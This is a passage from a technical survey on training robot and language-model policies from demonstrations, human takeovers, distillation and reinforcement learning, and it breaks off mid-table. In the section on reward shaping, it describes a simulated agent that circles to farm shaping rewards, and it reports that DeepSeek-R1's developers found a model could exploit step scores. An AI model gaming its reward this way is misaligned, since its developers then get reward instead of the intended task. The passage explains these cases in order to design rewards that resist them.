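An episode in which an operator takes over contains the policy's ordinary work, the lead-up to the mistake, the correction, and the policy's work after it regains control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends storing all four parts, along with what triggered the takeover, the policy's proposed action, the action the robot carried out, and the outcome. If the log doesn't show who was in control, an episode that the operator rescued looks like a success for the policy.

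The correction is the obvious part to learn from, but it needs some cleaning. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained robots this way, using only the operators' actions as targets and filtering out those around the switch in control, when people hesitate or move the controls abruptly. The operator's purpose also matters. Someone supervising a robot that washes a cup may pull the arm back to prevent a drop, reposition the cup, or finish the washing. Pulling back shows the robot how to avoid damage but not how to clean a cup.

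Training on the frames just before an operator takes over can reinforce the policy's mistakes. Suppose the policy lowers the adapter too far to one side and the operator takes over three seconds later. At 30 actions a second, the log now has 90 examples of this mistake. If the operator then completes the task, the episode counts as a success, and a rule that trains on every frame of a successful episode will treat all 90 as correct. The next policy becomes more likely to make the mistake. At best, it also learns the operator's correction, so it makes the mistake and then recovers every time.

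Sirius, the method in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), handles this with weights. It sorts the frames into demonstrations, corrections, ordinary robot actions and the stretch just before a takeover. A frame of class $c$ gets the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. If corrections make up 5% of the frames and should count for 25%, each gets a weight of 5. If the lead-ups make up 4% and should count for 1%, each gets 0.25. Developers still have to decide how far back a lead-up reaches. A cut that is too short leaves bad actions in the data, and one that is too long discounts good ones.

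Training a policy on its own ordinary work is fairly safe but adds little, since the policy can already do that work. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, trained robots on their own successful episodes in seven simulated and real tasks. The gains were around 10%, and collecting a few more human demonstrations was consistently a better use of the same effort.

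Some developers use the lead-up as a counterexample instead of discarding it. For the robot model *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), the operator pauses the robot near a failure, moves it back to an earlier point in the recording and demonstrates a better continuation. This gives a bad segment and a good one from the same starting point. An extra input tells the network which kind it is learning. In operation, the robot computes an action of each kind, $a_-$ and $a_+$, and goes slightly beyond the good one, away from the bad one:

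$$a = a_- + 1.25\,(a_+ - a_-)$$

On plugging in an Ethernet cable, this policy succeeded in 21 of 30 trials, compared with 18 of 30 for a method that learned a value function from the same data. The difference is small, but the first method also led after each earlier round of data collection. The operator can use the first method only where the scene can be returned to its earlier state, so it wouldn't work after a drink has spilled. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* gets a similar pair without the failure by matching the movement the policy was about to make with the one the operator made instead.

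### A teacher that scores every token

Like the handwriting policy, a language model builds on its own earlier output. In supervised fine-tuning it only continues an expert's text, so when it later writes a wrong line in a proof, it has to continue from a position the training text never covered. No person could supply the right next token after every token the model writes, but a stronger model can, by reading the finished text once and computing a probability for each token.

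Training one network to match the outputs of another is called *distillation*, and the two networks are the student and the teacher. A teacher network provides more than an expert's recorded choice does. In an example from Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, an expert at a crossroads simply turns right, whereas a teacher might give right 80% and left 20%. Distillation traditionally uses text from a fixed collection or from the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write the text and the teacher score it, and they drew on DAgger for the idea. One common form of the loss is

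$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the student's own answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, that token adds $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$ to the loss. A token to which both give the same probability adds nothing. The loss therefore identifies which tokens were mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning would give the student one score for the whole answer.

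Agarwal and colleagues tried several such losses and found that the best one depended on the task. In summarising, translation and arithmetic, their students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as students trained with the usual kinds of distillation.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, compared the computation needed for on-policy distillation and supervised fine-tuning in a post titled *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025). It started with a model of 8 billion parameters that had trained on 400,000 worked solutions and scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. The company estimated that supervised fine-tuning would need about 2 million solutions to reach the same score and would use 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether generating the solutions is counted. It extrapolated this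 estimate from a trend and didn't run the larger training.

The post also cites figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models for another 8-billion-parameter student:

| Training | AIME 2024 score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (distillation on the teacher's text) | 55.0% | not given |
| With reinforcement learning added | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation added | 74.4% | 1,800 |

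These costs exclude training the teacher. Distillation is clearly cheaper for a developer who already has a strong model and wants a small one, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to improve their best model.

In self-distillation, which several groups took up in 2026, a model given extra information teaches a copy of itself that lacks it. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give one copy an expert's demonstration and have it score the answers of a copy that hasn't seen the demonstration. The model learned new tasks better than with supervised fine-tuning and forgot less of what it already knew. Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the teacher copy feedback such as an error message. After reading why a program crashed, the model can often identify which tokens caused the crash. On hard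 problems, this method matched repeated sampling's chance of finding a solution with about a third as many attempts.

DAgger requires an expert that can label any situation, and the same requirement applies here. A teacher scoring a long argument with an early mistake may give high scores to text that fluently continues the mistake. In self-distillation, a model that misinterprets the demonstration will train itself on that misinterpretation.

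### How far corrections can go

Developers can run more copies of a teacher model as training grows, but they can't copy a human operator. In the study by Hoque and colleagues, even the method that needed the fewest human actions took 179 in 350 steps, so three robots kept a person busy about half the time. At that rate, six robots would need one person's full attention, not counting the time lost switching between them.

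Better policies need correction less often, but each remaining mistake takes longer to find. If a packing robot fails once in 100 episodes of two and a half minutes each, a person has to watch for over four hours to make one correction.

Takeovers are also better at repairing large errors than at making a robot faster. In *Meituan-Robotics-0*, corrections turned a garment-folding policy that had never succeeded into a working one. With further rounds of correction, the gains levelled off in garment folding and in a task with lettered blocks, but not in cable insertion. An operator steps in when the robot stalls, makes an error or is about to cause damage. If the robot packs the phone correctly but takes three minutes instead of two, the operator has no reason to take over, so the log contains no correction for the extra minute. Even if the operator did take over, the robot would learn to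 work at the operator's pace.

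## Practising when success is rarely rewarded

Reinforcement learning can speed up a robot that already packs the phone correctly. But the method needs some successes to learn from, and a poor policy may never produce one.

Consider a task with 20 two-way choices in a row, where the policy gets a reward of 1 only if all 20 are right. Guessing succeeds with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about once in a million attempts. If demonstrations have taught the policy to make each choice correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The waiting times below assume one attempt every four minutes, the pace of one robot in the phone-packing set-up.

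| Right at each choice | Attempts per success | Average wait for a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | 8 years |
| 60% | 27,351 | 76 days |
| 70% | 1,253 | 3.5 days |
| 80% | 87 | 6 hours |
| 90% | 8 | 33 minutes |
| 95% | 3 | 11 minutes |

In a task of 20 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 80% makes overall success about 12,000 times as frequent, while raising it from 90% to 95% only triples it. A system that roughly copies the expert is therefore often good enough to start practising.

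A better policy also learns more from each reward. For the 90% policy, a right first choice raises the chance of success from 12.2% to 13.5%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. The advantages are therefore +0.013 and −0.122, which are large enough to detect in a few hundred attempts. For the guessing policy, both advantages are about one in a million in size.

Many language model developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem. If the whole group fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. In groups of eight, the 90% policy succeeds at least once in about 65% of groups, and the guessing policy in about one in 131,000.

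Real tasks are usually more forgiving, since several actions may work and the robot can undo some mistakes. Even so, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a 0% success rate on all three tasks that robot arms practised without demonstrations or takeovers.

### Demonstrations that stay in the data

Q-learning trains a network to predict the return $Q(s,a)$ of each possible action, and the policy picks the action with the highest prediction. Training moves each prediction towards the target

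$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the network's own prediction for the next situation $s'$. The software keeps past steps in a *replay buffer* and reuses them many times. The formula works no matter who chose the action, so demonstrations can go into the same buffer.

However, a demonstration contains only the expert's action in each situation, and nothing corrects the predictions for the other actions. If one of them is too high by chance, the maximum in the formula selects it, and training passes the error back to earlier situations. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, prevented this with an imitation loss. Their method, DQfD, uses

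$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\,[Q(s,a) + m(a)] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and the margin $m(a)$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the network predicts a return of 2.0 for the expert's action and 1.5 for another, the loss is 1.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the predicted return for every other action is at least 0.8 below that for the expert's.

The full objective adds three more terms:

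$$J(Q) = J_1(Q) + \lambda_1 J_{10}(Q) + \lambda_2 J_E(Q) + \lambda_3 J_{L2}(Q)$$

$J_1$ is the squared distance from the target $y$. $J_{10}$ is the same, except that its target uses ten recorded rewards followed by the prediction, which carries a late reward back to earlier steps faster. $J_{L2}$ discourages large network weights. DQfD first trains on the demonstrations alone and then starts to play. It never deletes the demonstrations, and it applies the imitation loss only to them, so the policy can learn from its own episodes to act differently from the expert.

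Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve episodes of human play for each. Over the first million steps, it beat the same kind of learner without demonstrations in 41 games, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the player's best episode in 14 games. Pure copying did worse than the player in every game.

Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with alternatives in two games, and in both it worked better than filling the buffer with demonstrations only at the start. In the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD used the demonstrations increasingly often as training went on. It samples steps more often when the network predicts them badly, and demonstrations became useful again each time the policy reached a new screen.

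### Half expert data, half own experience

DQfD's margin requires a list of possible actions, such as the positions of a joystick, but a robot's joint moves continuously. *Actor-critic* methods handle continuous movements with two networks. The critic predicts $Q(s,a)$, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to output actions for which the critic predicts high values.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, built such a method, RLPD, without an imitation loss or any training before practice. They took half of every training batch from earlier recordings and half from the policy's own experience:

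$$L_Q = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}[\delta^2] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}[\delta^2], \qquad \delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $a'$ is the action the current policy would take in the next situation. With 20 demonstrations and 2,000 of the policy's own episodes, all equally long, each demonstrated frame is used in training 100 times as often as each of the policy's own frames. Early in practice, when the policy almost never succeeds, nearly all the rewards come from the demonstrated half of the training data.

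The critic can still overrate actions that neither half contains. Ball and colleagues limited this with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network so that the size of the last layer's weights limits how large the critic's predictions can be. They also trained ten critics together and made several updates per step of practice. In one test on three simulated hand tasks, RLPD beat the best earlier results with only 22 human demonstrations in total, but it made no progress on any of the tasks without layer normalisation.

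Across 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched the best earlier methods or beat them by up to 2.5 times. The exact share of recorded data mattered little, but training on recorded data alone failed.

### Takeovers during practice

*HIL-SERL*, the method of Luo and colleagues, adds live corrections to RLPD. It grew out of *SERL* (2024), a software package that uses RLPD on real robots. Training goes as follows:

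1. An operator collects about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images gives the reward of 1 or 0.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations for the expert buffer.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over when it gets stuck or heads for a situation it can't recover from.
4. The software stores the operator's actions in both the expert buffer and the robot's own buffer, and the policy's actions only in the latter.
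5. The operator takes over less often as the policy improves.

Kelly and colleagues trained the policy to copy what the operator did during takeovers. HIL-SERL uses takeovers as examples of what happens after an action, so the critic can give a clumsy correction a low value. In the 20-choice task, an operator who prevented half of the 90% policy's mistakes would raise accuracy on each choice to 95% and roughly triple the number of rewarded episodes. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the critic's predictions too high.

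The HIL-SERL experiments compared several combinations of human help and practice on three tasks. For the first two, the imitation policies were trained with the same number of practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of human takeovers. For the third, flipping an object in a pan, it is impractical for a person to take over, so the imitation policy learned from 200 demonstrations and HIL-SERL practised without takeovers.

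| Task | Imitation only | Practice only | Practice with 200 demonstrations | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 41% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all tasks, while imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt took six hours. The average time per attempt fell from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds because the discount factor makes an earlier reward worth more.

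These tasks are short, and each had its own policy. They are also easier to score and reset automatically than many household jobs. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 demonstrations and 700 labelled attempts to recognise a folded sock, but it still misjudged 10–20% of cases. When their robot practised hanging up an oven mitt, the mitt got stuck or fell out of reach about once in 100 attempts, so they tied a string to it that let the robot pull it back.

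### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Language model developers usually carry expert data into practice through the model itself. They fine-tune it on expert answers, keep a frozen copy as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and then maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a whole answer or episode, $R$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a reward of 1 or 0, the best policy under this objective has the success rate

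$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the reference policy's success rate. Starting from 12%, a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ allows more than 99.9%, and a strong one of $\beta = 1$ only 27%. If the reference policy guesses in the 20-choice task, even the weak penalty limits success to about 2%. The penalty therefore makes sense only if the reference policy is already fairly good.

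In a related approach, robot developers have trained policies to stay close to the demonstrations themselves. Luo and colleagues tested one such method, DAPG. Even with 200 demonstrations, it succeeded in only 8% of attempts on the memory card, 18% on the dashboard and 72% on the pan. They attribute these weak results to the method keeping the policy close to an imitation that wasn't good enough.

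### What is still in use

RLPD remains a common starting point. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added a training stage to it, and *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) replaced its random sampling with a rule that favours useful steps. HIL-SERL is still a standard comparison for real robots. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, starts from 20 demonstrations, adds live corrections and uses HIL-SERL as one of its baselines.

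DQfD's margin loss is now rarely used, but some methods still combine an imitation loss with Q-learning. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes ConRFT, which does this for vision-language-action models. RECAP, another recent method for such models, learns from demonstrations, corrections and practice. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy is still common in language model training, although some developers leave it out when training on mathematics.

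### The drop at the start of practice

A policy that has learned from expert data often gets worse when it starts to practise. In the 20-choice task, if the first updates lower the accuracy per choice from 90% to 80%, the success rate falls from 12% to 1%. The policy then loses most of the rewards that could help it recover.

One cause is an untrained critic. Behavioural cloning trains only the policy, so when the system switches to reinforcement learning, the critic's ratings are essentially random, and the policy starts to follow them. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated lunar lander in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2020). To address it, they trained the policy and critic together on demonstrations, then kept the imitation loss during practice and took 25% of each batch from the demonstrations.

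| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning only | −49 |
| Cloning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | −57 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations | 153 |
| Full remedy | 262 |
| Full remedy without the training before practice | 253 |
| Full remedy without the imitation loss | −106 |

The imitation loss therefore mattered far more than the head start. The lander's cloned policy was probably a more useful anchor than a copy that can't insert a memory card, which may explain DAPG's poor results. Each average comes from only three training runs, and the runs without the imitation loss varied widely.

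A critic trained on recordings can also fail because the recordings lack the learner's mistakes. Some methods deliberately give low values to unfamiliar actions so that the policy won't choose them. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces how this can lead to failure. During practice, the policy soon reaches slightly unfamiliar situations, which the critic rates too low. Each update then passes the low values back to the actions that led there, including good ones. On a simulated kitchen task, a cautious method of this kind called CQL fell to nearly 0% success once it stopped training on the old recordings, and never recovered. The same happened to IQL, a method that instead keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

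*Cal-QL* (2023) reduces the drop by keeping the cautious predictions from falling below the value of the recorded behaviour. It also provides evidence for the cause. In a maze task, CQL had no drop when the recordings covered a wide range of situations, but it did when they covered a narrower range.

Developers can also keep training on the old recordings. Both *Cal-QL* and Zhou and colleagues found that this prevents the worst of the drop but slows later improvement. Zhou and colleagues instead ran the trained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and added this experience to the buffer before updating anything. The critic then has examples of what this policy does, and training can continue without the old data.

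They tested this warm-up on a real robot inserting a peg. The policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before practice and in all 20 afterwards. The whole process took 18 minutes, including 11 for the warm-up. *SERL*, with the same earlier data in its buffer, succeeded in none of 20 trials after 50 minutes. That data came from an earlier reinforcement learning run and was of mixed quality, so the result doesn't show how *SERL* would have done with good demonstrations.

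Failures can also outweigh the expert data. In *AW-Opt*, Yan and Lu (2021) report that a method called AWAC learned from demonstrations but then collapsed during practice on all five of their sparse-reward tasks. They suspected that the many failed episodes had outweighed the few good ones. When they updated the policy only on successful episodes, the collapse stopped.

### Attempts that become too similar

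Practice can also stall without a drop in performance. A policy that finds one way to succeed repeats it, so its attempts become more alike. Similar attempts tend to get the same score, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ExToken*, trained a vision-language-action model from a single demonstration and found that its attempts grew steadily more similar and success levelled off early. The model learned about as well from the 512 most varied of each round's 1,024 attempts as from all of them.

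Their remedy is to sort the demonstrations into six styles and label each style. The model first learns to act in the style of a given label and then practises with different labels. In simulation, the average success rate rose from 96.8% to 98.2%. On a real robot folding clothes, with operators taking over when needed, the method succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 18 of 20 for a similar method without the labels.

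### Making the reward denser

Developers can also give rewards before the end of the task. Goecks and colleagues trained the lunar lander with a reward at every step and again with the same total given only at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations improved in the first case and made practically no progress in the second. Their method, which uses demonstrations, worked in both, so expert data can partly make up for sparse rewards.

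An intermediate reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a charging dock 10 metres away. To help it, a developer adds 0.1 for every metre it moves closer. Driving straight there earns 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2. But if moving away carries no penalty, the robot can drive in a circle two metres across, gaining about 0.2 on each lap as it moves up to two metres closer and then back. After 11 laps it has earned more than by docking, and it can keep going. A simulated bicycle rider in a 1998 study by Randløv and Alstrøm learned to circle in this way.

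Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of added reward avoids this. The developer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, which depends only on the situation, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the additions cancel except at the two ends:

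$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential counts as zero when the episode ends, the added rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$ under every policy. This total depends only on the starting state, so the added rewards don't change which policy is best.

With $\gamma = 1$, the developer could set $\Phi$ to −0.1 times the distance to the dock in metres. Moving a metre closer then adds 0.1 to the reward and moving a metre away subtracts 0.1, so a full circle adds nothing. The additions sum to 1 in every episode, so the robot's total is 2 if it docks and 1 if it circles until time runs out. The potential must count as zero at the end of failed episodes too, because otherwise the robot's score will depend on where it stops.

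A poor choice of $\Phi$ can slow learning but can't change the best policy. The ideal $\Phi$ is the best policy's value function. In the 20-choice task, this potential is 1 until the first mistake and 0 afterwards, so the policy gets −1 when it makes that mistake. But a developer would need to know every right choice already to write this function.

Hand-written potentials are also hard to define for camera images. Luo and colleagues note that designing them takes time and must be repeated for each task, so they kept the reward at the end. However, they added a small penalty for operating the gripper to discourage needless opening and closing.

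A network can instead estimate progress from the images. One simple way to train it is to label each frame of a demonstration by its position, so that frame 1,000 of 4,000 is 25% complete. The reward should then be the change in the estimate from one frame to the next. If the robot received the estimate itself as its reward in every frame, it would receive 90 for hovering at 90% for 100 frames, far more than for finishing at once. The estimate can still be wrong in situations that the demonstrations never covered.

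Developers can score each step of a language model's solution. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this without human labels. A model wrote several continuations from each step, and the step's score was the share that reached the correct answer. They then trained a second model to predict these scores and used its predictions as the reward. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, and on a harder set from 28.6% to 33.0%.

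Such scores are least reliable early in a long solution. In the 20-choice task, the 90% policy finishes correctly 13.5% of the time after one right choice. There is then a 31% chance that all eight continuations fail, which would make the right choice look like a mistake. After 15 right choices, that chance is less than 0.1%. Scoring every step this way also takes 160 continuations per solution. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reported in 2025 that they had tried and abandoned step-by-step scoring, partly because steps are hard to define and partly because the model could exploit the scores. They rewarded correct final answers instead.

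### Rare failures in driving

Driving reverses the problem. Human drivers succeed nearly all the time, so developers have plenty of demonstrations but few examples of narrowly avoided crashes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy at Waymo, a self-driving car company, on more than 100,000 miles of human driving. They combined imitation with a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

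$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{human}}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$$

Imitation alone did well in ordinary traffic. In the most difficult simulated situations, the combination reduced failures by more than 38%.

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same combination to train a policy that drives from camera images. The policy practised in photorealistic 3D reconstructions of real streets, with an imitation loss to keep its driving similar to a person's. It collided in 8.9% of test scenes with a high risk of collision, compared with 27.0% for the best policy trained by imitation alone. The other vehicles in these scenes repeated their recorded movements, so the test couldn't measure how the policy deals with drivers who react to it.

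## Robots trained by demonstration, correction and practice

HIL-SERL trained a separate, fairly small policy for each short task. Vision-language-action models are harder to improve through practice. They have billions of parameters, and many generate movements by *flow matching*, which, like the related diffusion policy, refines random numbers into an action. Many reinforcement learning methods need to know how probable the chosen action was, and this is hard to compute for a flow-matching model.

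*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by turning reinforcement learning into copying with an extra input. In its method, RECAP, the policy learns to copy all the recorded actions, good and bad, each tagged "positive" or "negative". When the robot later works on its own, the software always supplies the positive tag. The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP and published it in November 2025.

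### From outcome labels to tags

The policy and its value function first train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, training continues as follows:

1. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the task, with every action tagged positive.
2. Run the policy on the robots. People label each episode as a success or a failure, and an operator may take over to correct mistakes.
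3. Train the value function on all the data for this task, including failed attempts.
4. Use the value function to compute an advantage for each recorded action, and tag the action.
5. Train the policy on all the data with the new tags, then return to step 2 if another round is needed.

RECAP gives a reward of −1 per step and a large penalty for failure. In an episode that is going well, the value function therefore predicts the negative of the number of steps left. If failure is likely, it predicts a much lower value. The value function is a separate, smaller network that receives the same images and instruction as the policy. It learns by comparing its predictions with how each recorded episode continued.

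The advantage compares predictions 50 steps apart:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

The robot carries out 50 commands a second, so 50 steps cover one second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts 200 steps left, and one second later it predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = +30, because the robot took 50 steps and got 80 steps closer to the end. If the shirt slips during that second and the new prediction is 230, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 200 = −80.

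An advantage above zero doesn't guarantee a positive tag. For each task, the developers set a threshold that about 40% of the robot's practice data exceeded. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they raised it so that only about 10% passed. An action with an advantage of +30 could then get a negative tag because other actions saved more time.

Bayes' rule shows why the tag improves the policy:

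$$\pi(a \mid o, \text{positive}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,P(\text{positive} \mid o, a)}{P(\text{positive} \mid o)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. In the hand-over example, 75% of the recorded grips are firm and 25% are loose. Suppose the advantages are noisy, so that 50% of the firm grips and 10% of the loose ones get a positive tag. Then 40% of all grips have a positive tag (0.375 + 0.025), and 94% of those are firm. A policy that has learned the data well will therefore grip firmly 94% of the time when it receives the positive tag.

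The software leaves out the tag in 30% of training examples, so the network also learns how the data look without it. The robot can then exaggerate the difference that the tag makes:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o, \text{positive})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the policy with the positive tag. With $\beta = 2$ the share of firm grips rises from 94% to 99%. Amin and colleagues use values between 1.5 and 2.5 where this helps, because higher values can make the movements too aggressive.

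### Why corrections are always positive

RECAP tags every action in a correction as positive, whatever its advantage, on the assumption that the operator always acts well. Without this rule, the value function might penalise good corrections. For example, pulling the arm back from a collision may increase the number of steps left, and the data may contain few similar situations from which to learn a better prediction.

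The assumption is generous, since the operators' actions in the *Q-OIL* experiments were often no better than the robot's. Amin and colleagues note that human takeovers disrupt the robot's work and that even experts vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to demonstrate actions the policy wouldn't find by itself, and they rely on the robot's own episodes for finer improvements.

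Each round trains the policy and the value function from their pretrained versions again, instead of continuing from the previous round. The earlier recordings stay in the data, and the new value function tags them again. Restarting removes whatever the last policy had learned from wrong tags. If training always continued from the latest policy, such errors could accumulate. Amin and colleagues found that restarting helped prevent this drift, though they think continuing from the latest model might also work.

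### Laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes

The developers tested RECAP on a robot with two arms and three cameras.

| Task | Time limit | Episodes without corrections | Episodes with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round | none |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 |
| Assembling a cardboard box | 600 s | 600 per round | 360 per round |

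They measured the success rate and the *throughput*, or successful completions per hour. For the varied laundry, they scored only button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. On this task and on espresso, adding the robot's experience and the corrections more than doubled throughput compared with the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. The failure rate fell by about half. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

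The task with T-shirts and shorts is the clearest test of practice alone, because it used no corrections. The success rate rose to over 90% after the first round, and throughput was 50% higher after two rounds. According to Amin and colleagues, corrections were left out partly because they become difficult once the policy works almost as fast as the expert.

In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round of RECAP and reached twice its original level after the second, while the success rate rose in both rounds. Throughput can fall while the success rate rises if the robot becomes more reliable but slower. For example, a robot that succeeds in 70% of five-minute attempts completes 8.4 boxes an hour, and one that succeeds in 80% of seven-minute attempts completes 6.9. The only explanation Amin and colleagues give for the drop is that a long task needs more data. The corrections may also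 have contributed, since the policy copies the operator's pace as well as the operator's actions.

Another test examined whether RECAP could remove a single fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 episodes, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without any corrections or additional demonstrations, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 with corrections for the same test. The result shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault with a moderate amount of data, but it is weak evidence that practice alone can.

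The developers also trained policies on the same T-shirt data with two older methods. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) copies every action with a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. If the weight is $e^{A/50}$, an action with an advantage of +30 counts about nine times as much as one with −80. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) directly raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and limits the size of each update. Training was stable only when this limit was very tight, and the policy then improved little. RECAP had by far the highest throughput of the three.

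Amin and colleagues say the comparison slightly favours the older methods, because they trained on data that improved RECAP policies had collected. However, PPO normally trains on fresh data from the current policy, so having to reuse a fixed set of recordings put it at a disadvantage. The comparison therefore mainly supports RECAP for developers who collect data in large batches, and it covers only one task.

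In Physical Intelligence's longer runs, one robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

### One policy for eight tasks

RECAP produced a specialist for each task and stopped to retrain between rounds. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system, LWD, that trained one policy for eight tasks while 16 two-armed robots practised them. LWD sends the robots an updated policy every 50 training steps.

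LWD starts training with three kinds of recordings: demonstrations, episodes from older policies (including failures), and "play data", in which people guide the robot through situations where it tends to fail. It uses these to train a critic with the sparse reward of 1 or 0. The robots then practise, and an operator can take over when necessary. The new episodes go into training along with the old recordings.

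The critic predicts the value of a particular action, so its training target requires an estimate of the next situation's value. LWD bases this estimate only on recorded actions, because taking the highest value among all possible actions would favour those the critic overestimates. A second network predicts the distribution of the recorded actions' values in a given situation, and the target uses a high value from that distribution.

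Suppose the data contain ten actions for similar situations, seven with a predicted value of 0.3 and three with 0.8. The average is 0.45, but the value at the 80% point of the distribution is 0.8. The target therefore uses 0.8 as the situation's value, on the assumption that the policy can learn to choose the better actions. When the predicted distribution is very spread out, LWD uses a lower point; at the 60% point, for example, the value would be 0.3.

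LWD also uses its critic differently from how RECAP uses its value function. RECAP's tag makes some recorded kinds of action more likely than others, while LWD calculates which small change to an action would raise its predicted value and trains the policy to shift its actions that way. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy trained to copy demonstrations. This can improve a movement beyond any recorded version, provided the critic's predictions are accurate for actions that no robot has tried.

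Four of the robots restocked grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other 12 worked on four tasks of three to five minutes each: brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit juice and packing shoes. Each method that practised on the robots had four hours, or about 60 hours of robot data in total. On the four long tasks, the average scores were:

| Training | Average score on long tasks |
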